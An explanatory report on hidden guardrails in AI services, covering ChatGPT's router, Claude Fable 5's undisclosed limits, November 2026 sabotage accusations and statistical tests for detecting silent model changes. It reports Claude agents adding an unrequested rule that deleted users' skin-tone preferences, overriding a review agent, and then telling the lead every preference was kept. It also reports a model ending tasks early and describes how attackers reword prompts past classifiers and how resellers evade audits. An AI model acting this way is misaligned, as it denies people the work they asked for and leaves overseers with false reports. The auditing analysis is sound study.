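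Providers face a similar choice with caches. Gu and colleagues point out that a provider could delay cached responses to make them look uncached, which would deny users the faster replies but still save the provider computing time. *Mirage* (2026) describes a more selective defence, which equalises the time to first token only after probing of a particular prompt prefix passes a threshold. From then on, cached and uncached responses have the same distribution of times, except with a small probability. This guarantee assumes that the timing of later tokens reveals nothing more, so equalising only the first token's timing could fail if the rest of the reply arrived at different speeds for cached and uncached responses.

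## What happened when guardrails changed answers without saying so?

When a guardrail blocks an answer, users can see that they didn't get one, even if the operator disguises the timing of the block. A silent intervention is much harder to notice because users still get an answer, and it may look normal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed using silent interventions in widely used products. In November 2026, users accused Anthropic of secretly degrading their work again, which the company denied.

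### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, OpenAI was testing a router in ChatGPT that passed some messages to a stricter model without notifying the user, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*. ChatGPT head Nick Turley confirmed that this happened when a conversation turned to "sensitive or emotional topics". In a blog post that month, OpenAI had presented the idea as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", which would cover far fewer conversations.

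Users identified one of the stricter models as `gpt-5-chat-safety`, and after one user documented a switch, others reported similar results. A technical review published under the name Lex found that the router often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. There also seemed to be another model, `gpt-5-a-t-mini`, for messages that might be asking for something illegal. OpenAI has confirmed the switching, but the model names and the range of triggers come from users.

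Turley said that the switch became obvious only if a user asked ChatGPT about it. This is weak notice, because the router selects a model separately for each message, so the model that answers the question may not be the one that gave the earlier reply. And if Lex's review is right, a question about ChatGPT's own nature could trigger a switch.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said in its launch post that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). In the same post, it promised to tell users every time this happened.

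A fourth area appeared only in the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It covered "frontier LLM development", such as building the software for a large model's first stage of training, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since revised the card, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quoted the original the day after the launch. These safeguards, Anthropic wrote, "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. It would give less effective help instead, through methods such as these:

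- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, as soft gating does, but here the aim is to weaken the answer.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves most of the model unchanged. A provider could then switch those weights on for flagged requests only.

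None of these methods needs an error code or a different model name, so the response could look ordinary. Anthropic gave them as examples, so it is unclear which ones it used. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguards as "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities, so they acted while the system was handling a request. Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, to the point of apparent distress. Anthropic found no increase in signs of distress in the launched version, but the prototypes suggest that a clumsy hidden limit could leave traces in what the model writes.

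Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The rate at an affected organisation could be far higher than 0.03 percent. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of organisations, and each of those sent an average amount of traffic, the guardrail would have altered 30 percent of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they each sent ten times the average, it would have altered 3 percent.

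The backlash began within hours and centred on the paragraph in the card rather than on examples of degraded answers. On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Flagged requests now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers receive the `frontier_llm` category described earlier. Anthropic later said the hidden version had run for the first two days after launch.

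The hidden safeguards didn't use fallback at all, but some coverage confused them with the visible ones, which did. Noqta (2026) described "silent fallbacks" when a researcher typed "Hello" and when an immunologist used the word "cancer", although the launch post promised a notice for biology and cybersecurity fallbacks, and Goldman confirms that these were visible. Noqta also put the affected share at 0.05 percent, which doesn't match the figure in the card.

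The notice matters even when the switch is to a weaker model. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8 did the work so well that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

### The sabotage claims of November 2026

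The French site KultureGeek reported that Pietro Schirano, an entrepreneur who also does contract work for Anthropic, wrote on 24 November that Claude tried to sabotage AI research at every stage. He had built a tool called DoNotSabotage that sent AI research tasks to other companies' models. Other developers made similar accusations over the following days, and Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes several in detail.

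Astropulse, an artist who develops image generators, posted results from two pixel-art models. The one Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it had told him. Edwin Arbus, from Anthropic's communications team, replied that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", so this wasn't a side-by-side test. If Arbus is right, Neon may have benefited from work Claude had done.

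The best-documented complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs Keeper, a matchmaking company. He alleged that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore members' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. He then published records about the first allegation and said he was still collecting logs for the second.

According to those records, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every stated preference about looks unless doing so hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, two of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity and then skin tone, the first because it considered ethnicity a "protected trait". On 22 October, Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, Claude's review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. In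 November, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included, and another agent adopted the skin-tone rule in a new task.

Keeper says about 6.5 percent of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

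Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed the word "silently". On 22 October, Claude had also told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary sent with the code for review mentioned the change in one line. Kozloski answered that Keeper ships about a million lines of code a week, that no human had read every line, and that nobody had asked for the rule. Both points seem fair. Claude did disclose the change, but where the company was unlikely to see it, and its later message to the lead contradicted that disclosure.

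Arbus denied the general accusation on 28 November. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote, and he blamed much of the behaviour on "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during long tasks. He also said that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research when serving requests, apart from the mistake in June, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Some of the posts presented the original Fable 5 system card, which was still on Anthropic's site, as if it described current practice.

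### Guardrail, training or ordinary error?

A hidden guardrail explains the Keeper case poorly, although Anthropic's conduct in June makes one easier to suspect and the main evidence against one is a denial that outsiders can't easily check. The June safeguards targeted the development of frontier language models, which has little to do with dating preferences. Keeper's records also show that Claude's own agents wrote the rule, gave a reason for it and passed it on, which explains the case without a hidden component.

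The public evidence is less conclusive in Astropulse's case. His work was on image models, but Anthropic acknowledges that its `frontier_llm` classifier can also flag harmless machine-learning work. Today a flag should produce a visible refusal or fallback, so a guardrail could explain his results only if Anthropic were still running a hidden one.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of limit, set in training, that holds back Fable 5.2, a newer model, in areas that could directly speed up AI development. Two of these areas, according to KultureGeek, are optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas, and Anthropic says ordinary programming and traditional machine-learning research are unaffected.

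If a model never acquired an ability, that limit isn't a guardrail, so even a provider that disclosed every guardrail activation wouldn't notify the user. A researcher who gets a mediocre answer about chip programs may not be able to tell whether a guardrail or a missing ability caused it. Rewording the request might avoid a guardrail's classifier, but it wouldn't give the model the missing ability.

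The Fable 5.2 limits can't explain Keeper's problem either. Opus 5.5 is listed as a co-author of the commit (the saved code change) that removed the preferences, and Arbus says Opus 5.5 wasn't trained with those limits.

That leaves error and overcaution, which fit the Keeper records best. Other complaints describe rules that spread. Wappy, who develops software for running AI models, said that Claude had written fixed caps on text length into his code and that later Claude sessions had treated them as boundaries. Youssof Al Toukhi, a games developer, said Claude had treated a non-binding consultation paper as law and broken advertising tracking for 60 percent of his test players. His audit found 58 such policies in the game and attributed about 40 to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built.

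Anthropic's tests also found that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, often stopped too early. In open-ended research tasks, it ended 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions without running an experiment, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей*, a report on the Russian site iXBT. In repeated programming tests, it left achievable work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. Changing the model's instructions and the software around it reduced the problem. Someone who saw this behaviour in the middle of a research project could easily mistake it for a deliberate limit.

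Still, "overcaution" seems too mild a word for everything that happened in the Keeper case. It may explain why an agent dropped a preference, but it doesn't explain telling the lead that every preference was included. Even if Anthropic didn't train Claude to sabotage work, Claude may sometimes do so. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models sabotaging code in test scenarios. Keeper's records show what the agents did, but it is much harder to establish a motive from them.

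Some users tried to establish one by asking Claude. One of them pressed it about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," though it added that it couldn't confirm or rule out a motive. Drew Breunig, the founder of the company Cmpnd, objected that questioning a model about its own behaviour proves nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise, even when they made the right choice. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* adds that he considers interrogating a chatbot after a frustrating session a poor method. His objection is even stronger here, because the Claude that wrote this was judging another customer's case and had no memory of the work.

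Asking a different model avoids the apology, but the question can still be leading. Kozloski told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Wappy told it to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and it classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Nobody can tell whether 142 is unusual without the same audit of code written by people or by another model. Keeper's dated messages and code history are better evidence because they existed before anyone suspected sabotage, although Keeper selected them and Neon wrote the summary.

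In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that engineering mistakes had caused a month-long decline in Claude Code, after first implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Since ordinary mistakes can lower quality, a real drop is only weak evidence of a hidden guardrail. A company's initial denial is also weak evidence that quality hasn't dropped.

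As of 28 November, the dispute was unresolved. Arbus had asked for session identifiers so that Anthropic could investigate, and Astropulse was collecting his. Guillaume Verdon, a technology founder, asked instead for third-party audits, because Anthropic had hidden its safeguards before.

### Should providers disclose activations?

The argument over Fable 5 mixed complaints about Anthropic's restrictions with complaints that it had hidden them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restrictions themselves, because Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else. A visible notice doesn't answer his objection.

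*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement Anthropic made when it reversed the policy, explaining why it had hidden the limit. The company said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can be narrower, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

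*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains how silent guardrails hinder automated attacks. Many of these attacks send a request, check whether the guardrail flagged it, change the wording and try again. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this method to find prompts that get past Anthropic's classifiers. If the answer only gets a little worse, the attacker no longer has a clear signal to follow. A provider that does give that signal may have to flag a wider range of requests, including some harmless ones, to catch the reworded attacks.

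Commenters on the essay disagreed about how long this protection would last. One argued that a state or a large company would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat weak answers as refusals. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare the weak answers with. That seems right for an attacker with no baseline, but less so for one who can compare many answers on neighbouring topics.

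The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity safeguards if hiding works better. A model that pretended to look for vulnerabilities and reported finding none would be hard to catch. Anthropic's reasons for hiding safeguards apply at least as strongly to cybersecurity, which suggests that it saw some value in telling users.

The critics' main objection was that hidden limits also prevent honest users from noticing mistakes. Users who are told that a guardrail has flagged their harmless request can complain, and according to the essay, such complaints have made Anthropic's classifiers more accurate. Without that notice, nobody complains, and if the provider widened the guardrail's scope, outsiders couldn't tell whether the limits had grown or the model had got worse.

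Research suffers in a similar way. The term "frontier LLM development" is vague, and much AI safety research involves training models or studying their internals. The essayist asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the hidden safeguards. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5, even though the guardrail might never have affected their requests.

Silent guardrails would also make benchmarks harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, scored 84.3 percent. Anthropic could report that 20.9 percent of Fable's trials involved a safety refusal and a fallback to Opus 4.8. If the guardrail had silently weakened those answers instead, an outside evaluator would have seen only the lower score and might have mistaken it for the model's real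 ability.

The hidden limits also damaged trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he couldn't trust the best available model in his own field. He later praised the quick reversal but said it didn't fully repair the damage. The November dispute supports him, since five months later people were still citing those two days of hidden limits as a reason to suspect sabotage, even in cases with a more likely explanation.

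The critics have the better case on this evidence. Anthropic's argument was largely about speed, and the company announced a visible version the day after the launch. It warned that users might see more false positives with that version, but they can see them, report them and take the work elsewhere. The argument for silence would be stronger if a notice made it much easier to cause serious harm and the provider could show that the hidden guardrail almost never affected anyone else.

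### Arrangements between notice and silence

A provider has more choices than telling users everything or telling them nothing.

| Arrangement | Example | What the user learns | What an attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A notice every time | Fable 5 after the reversal | Which answers the guardrail affected | A clear signal for every attempt |
| An answer on request | ChatGPT's router in 2025 | Which model is replying, if they think to ask | Much the same signal, with an extra question |
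| A published policy without notices | Fable 5 at its launch | That the guardrail may affect some answers | Only the quality of the answers |
| Disclosure to auditors | Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 | The auditor's conclusions | Little, if the auditor withholds the details |

Fable 5's original safeguards were already a compromise of this kind. Anthropic had published the category, some possible methods and an estimate of the traffic, and withheld only the individual activations. The launch post didn't mention the fourth category, so more prominent disclosure would have removed one complaint, but researchers still couldn't have told which of their answers to trust.

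A provider could also send a notice that names the category but keep the threshold secret. This helps users, but an attacker may still be able to find the threshold. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, in order from harmless to blatant, and the guardrail flags every version past a certain point. By testing the middle remaining version each time, the attacker can rule out about half of them with each try and find the point in ten tries (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real classifiers don't flag requests this consistently, and a provider can suspend accounts that probe them. Without notices, both attackers and honest researchers would have to judge from the quality of the answers whether the guardrail had activated.

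A delayed report might affect attackers and researchers differently. At the end of each month, the provider could tell each organisation how many of its requests the guardrail had altered, and in which category. An attacker would see only monthly totals instead of learning whether each attempt had triggered the guardrail. A researcher would learn that some results were unreliable, though possibly after publishing them. They wouldn't know which ones without a list of the affected requests.

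If the provider disclosed the details only to vetted auditors, it could keep them from attackers and still have its claims checked independently. Anthropic did something similar when it gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria and tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence the public couldn't see. An auditor with similar access to a guardrail could check whether it really affected 0.03 percent of traffic and how many of those requests were harmless.

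An audit like that could also have tested Anthropic's November denial. But Astropulse would not have learned whether a guardrail had altered his own sessions unless the auditor could look up individual requests and was allowed to tell him the result.

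## How can a silent change in the answers be detected?

A single answer cannot prove a silent intervention. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce good code one time and weak code the next with no guardrail involved. To detect a silent change, a tester has to collect many answers and compare them, as a group, with the answers the unaltered model would give.

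Most tests for silent changes were developed to catch companies that resell access to a model but secretly save money by delivering a smaller one or a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely. The tests do this well. They work much less well on a guardrail that alters only a few answers, but they are the best starting point.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

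The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. The version that worked best simply counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. If *k* is that count, the difference between the two sets for one prompt is:

MMD = average *k*(reference, reference) + average *k*(service, service) − 2 × average *k*(reference, service)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. In an invented example, two reference answers to the same prompt match in 20 of their 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. But a reference answer and a service answer match in only 14 on average, so the MMD is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the service ran the same model, a reference answer and a service answer would also match in about 20 positions, and the MMD would be close to 0.

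To judge whether an MMD of 12 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the MMD. The p-value is the fraction of 1,000 such random splits that give an MMD of 12 or more.

With 25 prompts, about 10 answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent against changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

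A reseller can defeat the test by swapping the model for only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a full model with answers from its quantized copy. When the copy supplied 20 percent of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5 percent, the rate expected from false alarms alone. They also describe a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model.

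Trivial differences can also cause the test to flag a service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that it flagged one service running a Mistral model in essentially every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and because the test compares answers position by position, this misaligned everything that followed. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21 percent of the time.

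### Fewer requests, smaller differences

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 prompts, the tester also collects 100 answers from a local copy of the model. Every answer gets a score for how unexpected its words are to the local copy. The tester then ranks the service's answer among the reference answers for that prompt:

*r* = (number of reference answers with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) ÷ 100

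*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 values of *r* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 10 of them should be above 0.9, for example, and 40 would be very suspicious. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is:

ω² = 1 ÷ (12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1) ÷ (2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

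Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value, so each term compares a value with where it would fall if the values were evenly spread.

The researchers varied the share of altered answers from 0 to 100 percent and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 86 and 90 percent for models with a hidden jailbreak prompt, 39 to 64 percent for 4-bit quantized copies, and about 5 percent for the 8-bit copies of two models, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. The jailbreak result is encouraging because prompt modification was one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden safeguards, but a jailbreak prompt probably changes the answers far more than a discreet guardrail would. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so it can't be used to audit Claude or GPT.

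Some services return more than text. They also report log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several candidate tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these numbers. After repeating this, they average each token's log probability over an earlier and a later set of requests. Their statistic is the mean gap between the two averages:

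*S* = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ |earlier average − later average|

The method scored 0.915 on a benchmark of small changes to five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with the method, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't establish what had happened in each case. When they asked about some of the earlier ones, two providers said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned. Anthropic didn't offer them as of March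 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues do without log probabilities by finding prompts for which the model has two equally likely first tokens. A slight change to the model can make one of the two more likely, which shows up in ordinary text.

For current commercial models, the most practical test may be the one that Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. The tester asks the service five questions that each require a simple choice, such as picking a number, a letter or a colour. One model may pick the same number far more often than another. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service.

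A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each question. The tester then combines the five:

*T* = average of tan[π(½ − *p*)]

combined *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*) ÷ π

This formula gives most weight to very small p-values. If one question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.5, *T* is about 637 and the combined p-value is 0.0005. One question with a very small p-value is therefore enough to detect a difference between the two models, even if they answer the other four alike.

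With 250 requests, costing no more than five cents, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time for the four models that Miao and colleagues examined most closely. However, adding a short system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or changing the output limit sometimes made it reject a service that was still running the right model. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, made it reject GPT-6 Sol every time. A rejection could therefore be caused by a different model, a hidden prompt or a change of settings.

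### Checking the same service month after month

When an auditor monitors a service over time, repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) solve this in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* with a test that lets the auditor check the results after every batch.

The auditor sends each prompt to the original version of the model and to the current one. A scoring function rates both answers between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets that the two versions differ. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which version. If *b* is the original version's score on the new prompt and *b′* is the current version's, the bet multiplies the auditor's money by:

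*S* = (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) ÷ *e*^ε

The auditor starts with 1 unit and raises the alarm if the total reaches 20. If the versions don't differ by more than the tolerance ε, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The probability of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. An ordinary test limits false alarms to 5 percent only if the auditor looks once.

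The tolerance sets how much change the auditor will accept. Suppose φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*) is 0.2 on every prompt. With a tolerance of 0, the auditor's money grows by 20 percent per prompt and passes 20 after 17 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, it grows by about 9 percent per prompt and passes 20 after 37. If the difference were 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.1, the auditor would lose money and probably never raise the alarm, as intended. Real scores vary from prompt to prompt, so real tests take longer.

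In the toxicity study, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in small steps, saving ten versions of each. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80 percent of the time. When they compared an unaltered model with itself, fewer than 5 percent of the tests falsely reported a change.

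The researchers also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its answers became more toxic. To avoid alarms for trivial changes, they set the test's tolerance to 0.0038, the difference that changing only the sampling settings produced. The test still detected the altered models, and it needed the fewest prompts for those that had changed most.

In the translation study, the researchers also considered a developer who wants to know only about large changes. They set the tolerance at the difference between Llama 3's output for a plain request and its output for a request with worked examples. They compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model that translates much better, and the test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

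An auditor could use this method to look for a hidden guardrail by scoring the quality of answers. But Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A guardrail that acts on one narrow topic is such a change.

### Why rare activations escape

Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguards would affect 0.03 percent of traffic. If a tester sends *n* requests chosen at random from ordinary traffic, the chance of meeting at least one activation is:

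1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

A tester would have to send about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one activation, and still wouldn't know which answers the guardrail had altered. If the model normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and every activation makes the answer wrong, the guardrail would lower the overall score from 80 to 79.976 percent. Detecting that drop with 80 percent power would take about 44 million requests to the service and the same number to a reference.

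The best current tests for partial substitution are far from detecting a share as small as 0.03 percent. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of their knowledge. In four comparisons of similar models, it detected the mixture 95 percent of the time only once the substitute supplied between 22 and 55 percent of the answers, depending on the comparison. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, report detecting a 10 percent share with a few hundred requests, while staying within their false-alarm limit for all 26 honest services they tested. That share is still more than 300 times 0.03 percent.

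Estimating the share directly doesn't help either. In simulations with 500 answers to each of their five questions, Miao and colleagues' estimates of the substitute's share were typically off by just under 2 percentage points, which would hide a share of 0.03 percent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proves that if two substitutes leave the same signature in the answers, a tester can estimate their combined share but not how much came from each.

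A more basic problem is that these tests usually send harmless, general prompts. A guardrail against helping with AI research should not react to the letter "x" or a request to pick a colour, so a service could pass all of these tests with its guardrail working as intended.

A permanent change to the model would be easier to detect with unrelated prompts than a guardrail that acts only on flagged requests, because such a guardrail doesn't affect the answers to other requests. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 on computer code, their test detected the change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles, even after a single pass through the training data.

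Most of these tests start a new conversation for each prompt, but guardrails can also act partway through one. A substitute model that takes over later receives the first model's text as input and may continue in a similar style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes how a service could hide a switch by making it late in the conversation and keeping the original text in the history. A test that gave both models the same history still detected the switch 81 percent of the time for closed models. A tester who suspects a change partway through should therefore replay the whole conversation on the reference model, not just the last question.

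### Paired tasks

Random sampling is inefficient when the tester already suspects a topic. If a guardrail flags half of all requests on that topic, five such requests have a 97 percent chance of triggering it at least once. It is difficult to show that weak answers on the topic come from a guardrail, because the model may simply be worse at that topic.

A tester can write tasks in pairs, with one task inside the suspected topic and one outside it, as similar as possible in every other way. For example, one task could be to explain why a program that trains a language model runs out of memory, and the other to explain the same fault in a program that forecasts electricity demand. The tester sends both tasks to the service and to a reference model without the guardrail, then marks the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

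These results are invented:

| | Correct outside the topic | Correct inside the topic | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tested service | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| Reference without the guardrail | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

The reference also does slightly worse inside the topic, so those tasks are probably a little harder. Subtracting its drop from the service's gives the excess drop:

(82 − 61) − (80 − 76) = 17 points

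Whether 17 points is convincing depends on the number of tasks. If each of the four scores is a fraction *p* of *n* answers, the standard error of the excess drop is approximately:

√[sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four scores ÷ *n*]

With 100 pairs, the standard error is 8.5 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 34, which barely excludes zero. With 400 pairs, it runs from about 9 to 25. The calculation treats the four scores as independent, but both systems attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so the real uncertainty is usually somewhat smaller.

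The tester should choose the topic before seeing any results, or correct for the number of topics tried. The tasks should also be new and unpublished, so that the provider can't recognise them in the way Cai and colleagues describe.

An excess drop of 17 points doesn't show how often the guardrail acted. The reference suggests the service should have scored about 78 percent inside the topic. A guardrail could lower that to 61 by ruining 22 percent of the answers and leaving the rest alone, or by making every answer slightly worse. Running each task ten times would help to distinguish these two cases. If the service fails some tasks every time and does as well as expected on the others, something may be affecting only particular requests. If its success rate is a little lower on nearly every task, the cause is more likely to be general.

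The design can also miss a real guardrail. If the guardrail flags the electricity program too, scores will fall on both sides of the pair and the excess drop will shrink. Including a third set of tasks from an unrelated field would help catch this.

### What else could lower the score?

The most obvious alternative explanation is difficulty. The reference's drop corrects for tasks that are harder in general, but some feature of the inside tasks might make them harder for the tested model and not for the reference. Repeating the study with new pairs by a different writer would make this less likely. If the excess drop disappears, the first set of tasks probably caused it.

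Uneven training is harder to exclude. One model may have seen less material on the topic than another, or its developer may have held it back deliberately, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2. If the reference is a different model, uneven training could easily cause an excess drop, and repeating the test would reproduce the drop. The ideal reference is the same model without the guardrail. The tester can run that version of an open model, but usually only the provider can supply it for a commercial one.

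Without that reference, the tester can try disguising the topic by rewriting the language-model task to describe the same calculation without mentioning language models. The score should recover if a guardrail was reacting to the wording, but not if the model lacks the ability. A recovery would be good evidence of a guardrail, but the rewritten task might also be easier, so the tester has to run it on the reference too. A score that stays low is weaker evidence, because a good classifier could still recognise the topic.

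Mixing the tasks in random order, as in the earlier tests, keeps an ordinary update from affecting only one side of the comparison. The tester can also run Miao and colleagues' five questions, which can't detect the guardrail themselves, at the beginning and the end. If the answers have shifted, the provider has probably changed something for everyone, and the tester should start again.

A test also needs to account for settings, because a reseller's hidden prompt or a short output limit could hurt long technical answers more than others. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can blame a low score on temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, if it doesn't disclose the temperature it uses. The test also needs to count refusals and visible fallbacks separately, because otherwise an intervention the service disclosed could look like a silent one.

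After these checks, a large excess drop that recurs with new tasks and shrinks when the tester disguises the topic would be strong evidence that the service treats the topic differently. The provider could resolve most of the remaining doubt by disclosing which model version answered and running the same tasks with the guardrail off. The guardrail caused the drop if the inside score then rises from 61 to about 78 percent, and something else did if it stays at 61.

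## What can an auditor establish about a deployed guardrail?

An auditor usually starts with a company's claim about its guardrail and has to decide how much of that claim the evidence supports. Most such claims concern whether a guardrail is present, which categories of request it covers, how often it stops harmless requests, whether it has changed since the last test, or whether it still acts when a component fails.

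An invented audit can illustrate all five. An online furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant on a rented model. The shop says its guardrail checks every request and blocks medical questions, prompt injections and abusive language. It hires an auditor, gives written permission to test the live assistant through a test account, and sets up a separate copy for any test that could disrupt customers. The auditor starts with only black-box access.

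### Is a guardrail present?

The auditor sends 20 ordinary questions about orders and 20 medical questions, such as how long a sprained ankle takes to heal, in random order. Medical questions suit this test because the main model has no safety reason to refuse them. To check this, the auditor sends the 20 medical questions directly to the rented model, which answers them all.

The assistant answers every ordinary question, but it replies "Let's get back to your order" to 18 of the medical ones, each time within half a second. The model probably didn't write those 18 replies, because its fastest answer takes 1.2 seconds even when the auditor asks questions that need only a few words in reply. The wording alone wouldn't prove much, since the shop may have told the model to use that sentence whenever a customer asks about something other than furniture.

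The auditor can conclude that a guardrail blocked requests on the live assistant that day. If the assistant had answered all 20 medical questions, the auditor could have concluded only that these questions hadn't visibly activated a guardrail, not that there was none. Hackett and Garraghan warn against the easiest mistake, which is to count any refusal as a sign of a working guardrail.

The sentence and the speed together give the auditor a fingerprint. Before the main test, the auditor writes down how to classify each refusal:

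- It came from the guardrail if it matches the fixed sentence exactly and arrives within a second.
- It came from the model if it discusses the details of the request and takes at least 1.2 seconds.
- Any other refusal is undecided.

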